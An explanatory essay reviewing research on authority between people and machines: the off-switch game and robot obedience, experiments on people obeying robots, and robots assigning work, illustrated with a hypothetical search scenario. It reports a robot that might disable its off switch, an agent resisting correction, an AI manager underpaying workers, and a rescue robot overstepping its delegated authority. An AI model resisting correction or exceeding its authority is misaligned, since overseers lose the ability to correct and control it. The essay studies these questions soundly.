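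Soft blocks avoid some of this trouble, and Inagaki notes that drivers sometimes prefer them. But Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that drivers' mistaken reasoning could make soft blocks less effective, just as warnings sometimes failed. For example, a driver who has just watched one fast car go past may assume that the road is now clear and that the stiff wheel is a fault, and push through the block.

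*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) separates the authority to act when a person is unable to from the authority to prevent what a person wants to do, and regards only the second as controversial. A fighter aircraft that pulls up after its pilot has lost consciousness uses the first. The agent at the ford would use the second, since Jonas is alert and wants to cross. If the conjecture is right, he'll resent a dead engine more than a bike that braked for a fallen tree he had missed.

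The law has also been cautious about automatic action. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if the human must always be in control, even automatic braking is not allowed. But some more recent rules require automatic action. For example, a United Nations regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024, *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*).

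### The case for letting a person decide

In the car, the driver and the computer both know the goal is to avoid a crash, but the computer may detect the danger sooner. In many other tasks, the machine is unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them decide.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this reason with a simple game. A robot's only aim is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure whether its plan will be good for that person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The plan's value to the person, U, may be positive or negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value of U.

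If the person always chooses correctly, good plans go ahead and bad ones stop, so on average the robot never does worse by waiting. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off. With a person who makes no mistakes, Δ is never negative. It is greater than zero whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

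For example, suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, because the person lets the plan go ahead if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 40 percent. If the robot is 95 percent sure the plan is good, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is below 5 percent. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, waiting beats acting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

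Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler would barely know when to stop it.

They also derive a formula for a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's probabilities for U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

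Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the person's probability of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because the person's choices depend on how good the plan is. The second is what it would expect to lose if the off switch were triggered at random. Waiting is worthwhile only when the gain is larger, which requires the robot to be unsure how good the plan is and the person to choose sensibly.

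The same reasoning explains the result about obedient drivers. If the person's choice is unrelated to the plan's value, waiting means the robot sometimes acts and sometimes switches off, which on average can't be better than always taking the better option. In both models, a human veto is valuable only when the person uses it more often against bad actions than against good ones.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. In their version, the value of waiting is

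P(good) × P(allowed|good) × average gain + P(bad) × P(allowed|bad) × average loss

with the loss written as a negative number. This helps when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the agent is thinking of sending Jonas across the ford. It gives the crossing a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 unit, for the time saved, and a 10 percent chance of being worth −50, because he may drown. Sending him at once is worth −4.1 on average, so the agent should not do it. If it asks Mara, and she approves 90 percent of good crossings and 5 percent of bad ones, asking is worth 0.56. But if she approves 20 percent of bad crossings, asking is worth −0.19, and the agent would do better to drop the idea without asking.

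### Where the case for deferring weakens

The off-switch game assumes that waiting for a person to decide does no harm. This is reasonable if the robot proposes to reorganise a filing system, but not if it has to brake. The more harm a delay does, the better the person's decisions must be to make up for it. The off-switch game therefore gives little support for a human veto in the last second before a crash, which is where Inagaki and Sheridan's case for automatic action is strongest.

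The game also assumes that the person knows what the plan is worth. Jonas may know exactly how much risk he would accept to save the walker and still misjudge the crossing, because he can't see the gauge upstream. *The Off-Switch Game* notes the reverse case in a footnote: even a robot that knows exactly what people want may lack some key fact, and a person who has that fact may need to stop it. The red shape on the far bank could be such a fact. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models both cases by giving the person and the AI separate, incomplete observations.

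The robot's deference also depends on the off switch being its only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Carey's point that an agent with a wrong starting assumption about a person's rationality or values may still resist correction. An agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference has no reason of this kind to defer.

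Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated doubts about what people want is easier to switch off but less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. If an agent asked Mara to approve every turn in the track, she could plan the routes faster herself.

### When a robot should disobey

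*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot learns about the person's preferences from the orders and decides each time whether to obey.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person does make mistakes, the robot can do more for them by working out what they want and sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are right. The long-run gain is larger when the person makes many mistakes, but the robot also learns more slowly because that person's orders are a poor guide to what they want.

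The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of these considerations out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they instead added irrelevant considerations to the right ones, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

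Suppose the agent plans routes by distance, time and depth of water. Mara orders it to send Jonas along a track that is longer, slower and more deeply flooded than another, because a farmer has heard shouting there. The order looks like a mistake however the agent weighs the three factors, so the agent disregards it. The agent is confident in this decision but wrong, because nobody told it that witness reports matter.

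Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its own reasoning would have led it to follow the person's first order. If it would often have refused, it is probably wrong about what people want and should keep obeying. In their simulations, ten orders were enough for this method to improve the robot's results when considerations were missing, and it did no lasting harm when nothing was missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

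The same reasoning applies when a machine gives the orders and a person has to decide whether to follow them. Jonas could do better than always obeying if he knew when the agent was likely to be wrong. But he is deciding from what he can see at the ford, without the gauge reading, so he is likely to disobey too often.

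## Experiments on whether people obey a machine

In the braking example, giving orders was the best choice only if drivers followed right orders much more often than wrong ones. Experiments on obedience could in principle measure how often people follow each kind. But most of them measure how long people will continue a dull job because a robot tells them to, which is weak evidence of how well people judge a machine's orders.

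### Orders to carry on with dull work

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada in which people changed the endings of file names from .jpg to .png by hand. The first batch had 10 files, and later batches grew to 5,000. The researchers said they needed the data for machine learning, but they wanted to see what happened when somebody tried to stop. They told participants three times that they could stop whenever they liked.

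Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. Anyone who tried to quit was given up to four increasingly firm replies, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue". Those who still refused could leave, and everyone else stopped after 80 minutes. The script followed Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist pressed people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks.

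When a human gave the orders, 86 percent of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent when a robot did. Two members of the team write in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that the team had expected people to ignore the robot. Instead, participants argued with it and proposed compromises, but many still carried on. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken.

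So a knee-high robot can get many people to do something they would rather not do. The experiment is less useful for comparing robots with people, because the human giving orders was an adult in a lab coat, the robot sounded like a child, and nobody tested how long people would rename files for a human child.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, tried other machines in the same role. 38 percent of people worked to the end under a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, and 50 percent did under a computer server with lights and sounds. The figures for the human and the Nao were the same as before, 86 and 46 percent, so they probably come from the 2013 sessions rather than new ones.

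Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect on obedience from the robot's body, or from whether people thought it was autonomous or remotely controlled. They suspect that obedience depends more on how much authority people see in the robot. But one round of these comparisons had only 32 participants, so a moderate difference between the machines could easily have gone unnoticed.

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study with a harder task, reported in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. They asked 60 civilians and 91 US Air Force Academy cadets to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. Participants were to practise until they felt ready for a test, while a coach called Alex gave them feedback on each image. The first four times they tried to move on to the test, Alex urged them to keep practising. On the fifth attempt, the practice ended and the experimenter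 told them there was no test.

Alex was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba. Some cadets instead had Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The table gives the average number of minutes between a participant's first and fifth attempts to stop.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | not tested | 7.8 |

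Cadets live under a strict chain of command, but they obeyed the robots for no longer than the civilians did. Baxter's size gave it no advantage either. The human coach did better with cadets than with civilians, but she was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participants were in their first year. Her rank, which the robots lacked, may account for part of the gap.

The study's practice times are hard to interpret for two reasons. Haring and colleagues excluded seven civilians who had not finished within the hour, and these may have been among the most obedient. The study also had no group without a coach, so a plain message on the screen might have kept people practising just as long as the robots did. The team's earlier paper, from 2019, reported on some of the same cadets and adds no separate evidence.

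In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), participants at SWPS University in Poland again renamed files, supervised by either a person or Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. The supervisor spoke up whenever a participant seemed reluctant, for example after a pause of more than ten seconds. Seventy-five percent obeyed the human and 63 percent obeyed the robot, a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with 40 in the Manitoba study.

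People also got less done under the robot. They renamed 224 files on average, 37 percent fewer than the 355 under the human. SWPS University gives the average time per file as 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the human, but at 82 seconds each, 224 files would take more than five hours. The 82 seconds is therefore probably an average of each person's own average, which a few people who hardly worked could raise a lot. The number of files is a better guide to how much less people did under the robot.

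In the radar task, by contrast, people were about as accurate with a robot coach as with a human one. They expected a test, so they had their own reason to practise properly, whereas the people renaming files had no use for the result. If this explains the difference, putting an agent in charge would reduce effort less on the hillside than in a dull office job, because Jonas wants to find the walker no matter who gives the orders.

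### Orders to hurt somebody

People may give in over file names because little depends on them. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested obedience with more at stake, using a milder version of Milgram's procedure. Either a professor or a robot told participants to press up to ten buttons in turn. Each button supposedly gave a stronger shock than the last to a "student" in the next room, who was really an actor.

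In each group of 20, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. The other two refused at the seventh and ninth buttons under the professor, and at the eighth under the robot, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

The results don't establish that the robot had as much authority as the professor. Almost everybody obeyed both, so a difference had little room to appear, and with 20 people in a group the true rates could easily be 15 points apart. Two of the researchers have also written that shock experiments of this kind are not very realistic. But if the participants believed the shocks were real, obedience to robots isn't limited to harmless chores.

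### Where the robot's authority came from

In each of these experiments, a person had put the robot in charge, so a participant who kept renaming files may have been obeying the university and not the Nao. Cormier and colleagues mention a possible "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person" in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

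Borrowed authority makes it hard to tell whether people defer to robots as such. It matters less for predicting what happens in a team, where an agent usually has whatever authority a person has delegated to it. In obeying the recall, Jonas would also be obeying Mara. An experiment closer to the hillside case would need a supervisor the participants know and a stated limit on what the robot may order. Airline pilots are in a similar position when a collision-avoidance system tells them to climb, because they have trained for the order and know the rule that covers it.

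In at least one experiment, nobody explained beforehand what right a robot had to give people instructions. For *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot guard at the exit of a building and had it instruct people. About 60 percent complied, and those who complied thought the robot was less aggressive than those who refused did. Even without an explanation, people who find a guard at an exit will probably assume that the building's owner put it there. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025) argues that a robot's presence is not enough to secure compliance, and that people may ignore a robot that doesn't convey authority.

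Some of the robots were also controlled by a hidden person. In Manitoba, an operator in the next room controlled the Nao and could improvise its replies, while a blinking light on its chest covered the pauses. The operator may therefore explain some of the robot's success in arguments. But Haring's robots ran on a fixed program and did not answer unexpected questions, and people still practised for several more minutes when these robots told them to. The hidden operator also matters less than it did in 2013, because a language model can now carry on such an argument without one.

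Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, examined what happens when the robot runs the experiment itself. The robot, Pepper, tried to persuade 32 people to change their answers in tests of memory and attention. For some, Pepper was the experimenter and they dealt with no one else. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Each person did the tasks once with rewards for correct answers and once with penalties for wrong ones.

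The robot Pepper persuaded people more as a helper than as the experimenter, and more when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties. Saunderson suggests in the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel that it threatens their independence. Men seemed to resist the authoritative Pepper more than women did.

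Pepper may instead have been more persuasive as a helper because the human running the experiment had vouched for it, which put his authority behind it. Pepper's own authority and the human's backing changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments on whether authority helps a robot influence people and reports mixed results. In one experiment, participants worked with both a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. In another, people were less willing to comply when a robot handed out punishments. A robot may therefore gain more compliance by giving instructions than by threatening penalties, but the experiments differ too much to settle this.

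### Whether a higher rank helps

If people obey whoever ranks above them, Mara could make Jonas more likely to turn back by calling the agent his supervisor. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, tested such titles on 292 students. Each student worked with a partner called Chip, who was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a silver box. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

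The pair spent about 20 minutes collecting parts from drawers. Five times something went wrong, such as a drawer holding 11 green connectors when the list called for 12. The researchers measured how much the student relied on Chip by noting whether the student consulted him about these problems.

Chip's rank made almost no difference to this, with a correlation of −0.04, where 0 means no relation. Students blamed a higher-ranking Chip slightly more for mistakes (0.17) and gave him slightly less credit for successes (−0.13). Separately, students felt less responsible for the task when the robot had a face than when it was a silver box.

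However, Chip never behaved like a supervisor. In every version, it asked "What's first on the list?" and then said where to find each part, while the student set the pace. Students who had a "supervisor" still rated their own leadership at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who had a "subordinate". The experiment therefore tested the effect of a title without commands. A hidden man operated the robot and spoke for it, but excluding the 42 students who suspected that it wasn't autonomous did not change the pattern.

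Twenty years later, Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, gave agents military ranks. Their 31 participants played a simple air traffic game, guiding aircraft around a danger zone while an agent suggested routes. Every participant had a rank of two stars, and the agents had one, two or three. Some agents had a human face and voice, and others were silent and looked like machines. Each participant played 24 rounds and met every combination of rank and appearance.

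Gall and Stanton found that people trusted agents more when the agents had a low rank or looked human. People also took more of the blame for failures when they worked with these agents. All the agents were wrong equally often, so accuracy doesn't explain the extra trust. Gall and Stanton had expected people to accept more suggestions from a human-like agent of high rank, because soldiers tend to trust recommendations from their superiors.

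Even a three-star agent, which had a superior's rank, could only make suggestions in this game. People may resent advice from a superior but still obey orders from one. The sample was also small, although each person played 24 rounds, which partly makes up for it.

The two experiments' results are more consistent on blame than on trust. In both, people put more of the blame on a partner of higher rank. This is a drawback of giving an agent a higher rank, because the agent can't be held accountable. If Mara called the agent Jonas's supervisor, he might feel less responsible for his own decisions without becoming any more likely to turn back.

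Giving an AI a title can also make the people in charge of it less careful. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group published a randomised experiment with HR and finance managers in July 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker rather than as software. Mara may catch more of the agent's mistakes if she doesn't treat it as a colleague.

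### AI managers who judge and pay

More recent experiments have replaced desktop robots with on-screen AI managers. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. The participants worked under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The researchers had trained the AI on evaluation principles set by people.

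The AI gave lower ratings than the human managers and cut wages by 40 percent, but the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. Dong and colleagues attribute this to people being less upset by a poor rating from an AI than by one from a person. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", because workers' reactions normally restrain a manager who underpays them.

This result seems to conflict with the Polish study, in which people did less work under a robot. But Pepper stood near people and repeatedly prompted them, while the AI in Minecraft assessed work that they did on their own. People may accept a machine's assessment of their work more easily than its interruptions. The pay cut also shows again why Barnard's test of authority is a poor guide to whether an arrangement is fair, because the workers accepted the AI's decisions and were worse off as a result.

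In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put participants in teams of three to identify a robber. They randomly gave each team a human or AI manager, who picked the best player for a 50 pence bonus. They presented the manager as male, female or of no stated gender, and participants' gender biases about human managers carried over to AI ones. In a follow-up, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), every team had an AI manager, and its appearance also affected what participants thought of it.

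These findings suggest that giving an agent a name and a face to make it more acceptable is risky. If the hillside agent spoke with a woman's voice, Jonas might judge its recalls differently for the same gauge reading.

These managers judged the work and handed out money afterwards, but none of them gave workers an order they could refuse. Matthew Gombolay's experiments with a scheduling robot, which assigned people their tasks, come closer to command. Researchers still mostly have to guess from experiments with small robots how people respond when a language model gives them a direct order they think is wrong.

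### When the machine is wrong

Participants in the file-renaming studies had permission to stop or continue, so neither leaving after ten minutes nor staying for 80 was a mistake. The studies measure how far people give way under pressure, but they can't show whether people do so at the right times.

The radar task is more ambiguous. The scores were fake and always slightly above the pass mark, so Alex's insistence on more practice looked unnecessary. But earlier research had found that people need several hundred images to master the task, and participants first tried to move on after about 23. The coach may therefore have been giving good advice, and people may have been wrong to obey the robots for less time than the human. If the scores had been real, stopping early would have been more sensible.

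A better-known experiment gave some people a reason to doubt the machine. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, first had 26 people follow a guide robot when there was no emergency, and the robot guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the robot showed the way out. All 26 followed it, including the 13 it had just guided badly. In another small test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

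This is a different kind of obedience from the file-renaming. The Manitoba participants gave way to the robot although they wanted to stop, whereas people in a smoky building want to get out, and they followed the robot because they thought, or hoped, that it could lead them out. Some may have assumed that an emergency robot would be better at emergencies than at giving tours. They also had very little time to think, as Jonas does at the ford.

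Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people will learn from a machine's mistakes. In the braking example, drivers who met about ten false alarms for every real danger would soon ignore the orders. Robinette's participants had much less to learn from, because they had seen only one failure, and on a different kind of task. Jonas may also see only one failure during a search. If the agent sends him up a wrong track in the afternoon, he might still follow its directions into the river in the evening.

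An experiment to measure how often people follow right and wrong orders must give the same people both kinds and some way to tell them apart. Gall and Stanton's game met most of these requirements. Its agents made false positive and false negative errors 10 percent of the time, and participants could accept each suggestion, reject it or take over the aircraft themselves. But Gall and Stanton counted every accepted suggestion as a sign of trust, whether the route was good or bad. Counting accepted good and bad routes separately would show whether the extra trust in junior agents improved the teams' performance.

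Maj, who worked on both Polish studies, recommends programming robots to warn people that robots sometimes make mistakes. A general warning may not help much, because people might then follow fewer right orders as well as fewer wrong ones. It would be more useful for the agent to tell Jonas when its gauge reading is 20 minutes old, because he would know which of its orders to doubt.

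## Experiments that let a machine assign the work

The people who renamed files for a robot had nothing to gain from doing it well. In most teams, people want the job done, and a good plan helps them whoever makes it. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested how much of the planning people who wanted the job done would leave to a robot. They had described the first of the paper's two experiments in a shorter 2014 version with the same title.

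### A robot that assigns the jobs

In the first experiment, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 24 people aged 20 to 42 each joined a team that assembled parts of a Lego model from eight kits. The other two members were a PR2 (a wheeled robot with two arms) and a researcher who acted as an assistant. The team had to fetch each kit, which meant checking its parts at one of two stations and carrying them to the building area, and then build it. The robot could only fetch, while the people could do both. The three members shared the two stations and had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, so a careless plan could leave people waiting.

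Each participant worked under three arrangements, in an order that varied from person to person. In one, the participant assigned all 16 jobs. In another, the participant chose only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned all 16 jobs.

Even when participants assigned all the jobs, the robot decided the order and told people when to start each one. The experiment therefore varied who assigned the jobs but not who scheduled them.

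The robot planned with Tercio, a program that finds near-optimal schedules within seconds. Participants planned on paper, using a list of how long each team member took to do each job. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| The participant chose their own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
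| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The team finished 347 seconds sooner when the robot assigned all the work than when the participant did, but 285 of those seconds came from faster planning. Each participant drew up a full plan only once, so people would probably plan faster with practice. The assembly itself took 62 seconds less, or about 11 percent. Practice made a similar difference, as people's third round of assembly took 66 seconds less than their first. Varying the order of the arrangements kept practice from favouring the robot.

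### Why people let the robot decide

In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment, participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, less willing when they shared the decision with it, and least willing when they had to assign all the jobs themselves. The researchers had expected people to like sharing the decision best, because they could pick jobs they enjoyed without having to plan for everyone.

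Participants also rated 21 statements about the robot and the team after each round. Partial control did not come out ahead of full robot control on any of them. In the 2014 version, Gombolay and colleagues found that full robot control had a clear advantage over partial control on two statements, one about satisfaction with the team's performance and one about whether the team had worked as fast as possible. The 2015 version lists seven such statements, although the number of participants and the timings are the same. Both versions give significance tests for the ratings but no averages, so it is hard to tell how strong the preference was.

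Most participants' written comments also favoured the robot. One liked that its plans were free of "the ego of the team leader". But another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and a third warned that workers might resent a robot's orders and lose enough motivation to cancel out the time saved.

Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people would rather be on an efficient team than have a say in the schedule, if having a say slows the team down. That may be right, but the experiment gave people authority only together with the tedious task of planning. One participant said that "planning for three agents was a headache". Someone who is glad not to do the planning may still want the right to reject the schedule.

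Some participants proposed that the robot assign the jobs but that a person be able to override it if, for example, they became bored or overwhelmed. The experiment didn't include this option, so it gives good evidence that people will hand over the work of planning and much weaker evidence that they will give up a veto. Mara could therefore let the agent draw up every route while she keeps the power to cancel any of them.

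People who had some control also used it in ways that did not help the team. They gave themselves 11 to 12 percent more work than the robot would have given them, and they tended to have the robot fetch kits for them rather than for the assistant. Those who could choose only their own jobs were more likely to pick work that did not depend on anyone else. Fourteen of the 24 had more of this independent work than under the robot's plan, compared with 9 when they planned for the whole team. If Jonas could choose only his own part of the search, he might likewise pick an area he could cover alone when the team needed him to meet someone at the ford.

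### The same plans from a human co-leader

To check whether people simply like having anyone else do the planning, Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 24 people and replaced the robot with a human co-leader. The co-leader pretended to work out schedules with pen and paper while an experimenter secretly ran Tercio, so participants got plans from the same program but believed a person had made them. The co-leader also fetched kits at the robot's slow pace of two minutes each, which the researchers explained as the result of extra checks.

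The group with the human co-leader thought more highly of that person than the first group had of the robot. They felt more strongly that the co-leader liked and understood them, and that they and the co-leader trusted and respected each other. But the amount of authority the human had affected their answers to only two of the 21 statements, while the robot's ratings rose much more as it gained authority.

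Gombolay and colleagues take this as a reason to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, since authority could narrow the gap in how people value robots and humans. But the human's ratings started higher, so they had less room to rise. The researchers also ran the second experiment after seeing the results of the first, so they did not assign participants at random to a human or a robot.

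When participants chose only their own jobs, those with a robot co-leader took on about 12 percent more work than Tercio would have given them, while those with a human co-leader took on about 11 percent less. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that this is a form of the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long they need for a task and overestimate how long others need. On this view, people misjudge a robot more than they misjudge a person. But this explanation works only if participants ignored or distrusted the list they had of everyone's actual times. Those with a robot co-leader may also have been keener to do things themselves because working with a robot was new to them.

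### An easy case for a machine's authority

The robot had advantages that the hillside agent lacks. The goal was to finish quickly, everyone agreed on it, and it never changed. In Hackman's layers of authority, the robot managed the process while the researchers set the direction. The researchers had also timed each participant on every kit beforehand, which gave Tercio good data on what people could do.

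The machine's plans were close to the best possible, so the Lego builders had little reason to disobey. The results don't show whether people would recognise a bad assignment or how they would respond to one. Jonas would have a reason to object if the agent sent him to search a field that he knew the police had already covered.

The participants were also students and young professionals who worked with the robot for one 90-minute session, and none risked losing a job to it. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that factory workers might feel differently after years of working this way, and so might warehouse workers who already get their tasks from software.

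### What people lose when they stop planning

People who make a plan also learn what everyone is supposed to be doing. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people lose this knowledge when a robot does the planning. The experiment used the same kind of team and the same three arrangements, but each of the 20 participants worked under only one arrangement.

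Everyone had three minutes to study the schedule before work began. After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked the participant what each member was doing, had done and would do next. The researchers counted the wrong jobs the participant named and the correct ones the participant left out.

When the robot had assigned all the jobs, people made an average of 2.13 mistakes about what the team was currently doing, compared with 0.67 when they had chosen their own jobs and 1.00 when they had assigned every job. With the robot's assignments, they also made an average of 7.88 mistakes about jobs the team had already done, compared with 3.38 when they had made the whole plan. These numbers are rough because only about seven people worked under each arrangement, and some of the other differences could easily be chance. But people were also most confident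 that they knew what was going on when they had planned everything themselves, which fits the general pattern.

Gombolay and colleagues also asked who would do the remaining jobs if the robot became unavailable. That question comes closest to what Mara would face if the agent failed, but the paper reports no results for it.

They advise leaving the main authority with a person if that person is likely to have to step in, or if a poor intervention would have serious consequences. Both conditions hold on the hillside. The trauma surgeons described earlier could take back the lead within seconds partly because they had been watching from a few feet away. Mara would be reading a map on a road, and if the agent had planned every route, she might have to work out where Jonas was before she could help him.

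Mara may not need to know everything all the time. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), based on interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, describes the awareness a person needs as changing during the work. But Mara's need would rise suddenly when the agent failed, and she could hardly catch up on an hour of searching in two minutes.

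Whether the planner has a physical body may matter too. In a doctoral thesis, Gombolay (2017) reports that experts relied on a scheduling program more appropriately when it worked through a physical robot than through a computer. If that holds outside the experiments, people would rely less appropriately on an agent that only sends messages to a handset than on a robot like the PR2.

### Preferred jobs and busy people

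A robot that makes all the decisions can still take account of what people like doing. In another experiment, Gombolay and colleagues asked 18 people whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 chose building. The robot then made one plan that followed their preference, one that ignored it and one that went against it. People most wanted to work again with the robot that followed their preference and least with the one that went against it.

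However, people also had the most work when the robot went against their preferences, an average of 448 seconds, compared with 373 when it followed their preferences and 345 when it ignored them. People with more work tended to think better of the robot and the team, so the researchers ran a third experiment, also with 18 people, that varied the type and amount of work separately while keeping the team's finishing time about the same.

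People gave better ratings both when they had jobs they liked and when they had more to do. When they were busy with jobs they liked, they were also most convinced that the team had worked as fast as possible, although the team was no faster. The first Lego experiment found no clear link between idle time and satisfaction, but it did not vary idle time deliberately, so the later result is better evidence.

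This makes people's approval a poor guide to how well a machine assigns work. An agent could keep Jonas happy by sending him up one track after another, and he might be convinced that the search was efficient even if half of those tracks were not worth checking. The case for the robot in the first Lego experiment is stronger because the measured times were consistent with the ratings.

### Authority that changes as the work goes on

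In all these experiments, whoever had the authority to assign jobs at the start of a round kept it until the end. An alternative is to give a machine more authority when it does well and less when it does badly. Two recent projects have collected some data from people on such arrangements, and a third is a proposal tested only on simulated agents.

Kroon (2025), in *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied what happens when a robot oversteps its authority and then gives some up. Thirty people, recruited from Kroon's social network, each led a simulated search and rescue mission with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself, and the team had agreed that HelperBot would follow the person's commands. After four minutes, RescueBot called HelperBot away without asking the person.

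RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began to recommend actions that it had previously only announced, and the screen showed a button to bar RescueBot from using HelperBot. Kroon measured trust in the robot three times.

| What RescueBot did after overstepping | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to do better | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
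| Promised and gave up authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups. It fell further in the group where RescueBot gave up authority, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of what the robot had done and given them one more thing to manage.

The simulation also slowed down badly during the mission, and several participants complained about slow robots or confusing messages. These problems may explain much of the lost trust. Kroon had no group in which RescueBot behaved properly throughout, and none in which it overstepped without attempting a repair, so the experiment can't show how much the breach reduced trust or whether either repair was better than none.

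Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it at least once to bar RescueBot from using HelperBot. Eight of those nine later lifted the ban, five of the eight imposed it again, and two of those five lifted it a second time, so only four people still had the ban in place at the end. One participant wrote that "you don't need full control over the robots" as long as they keep reporting what they are doing, but also complained that RescueBot had taken HelperBot just when the participant needed it.

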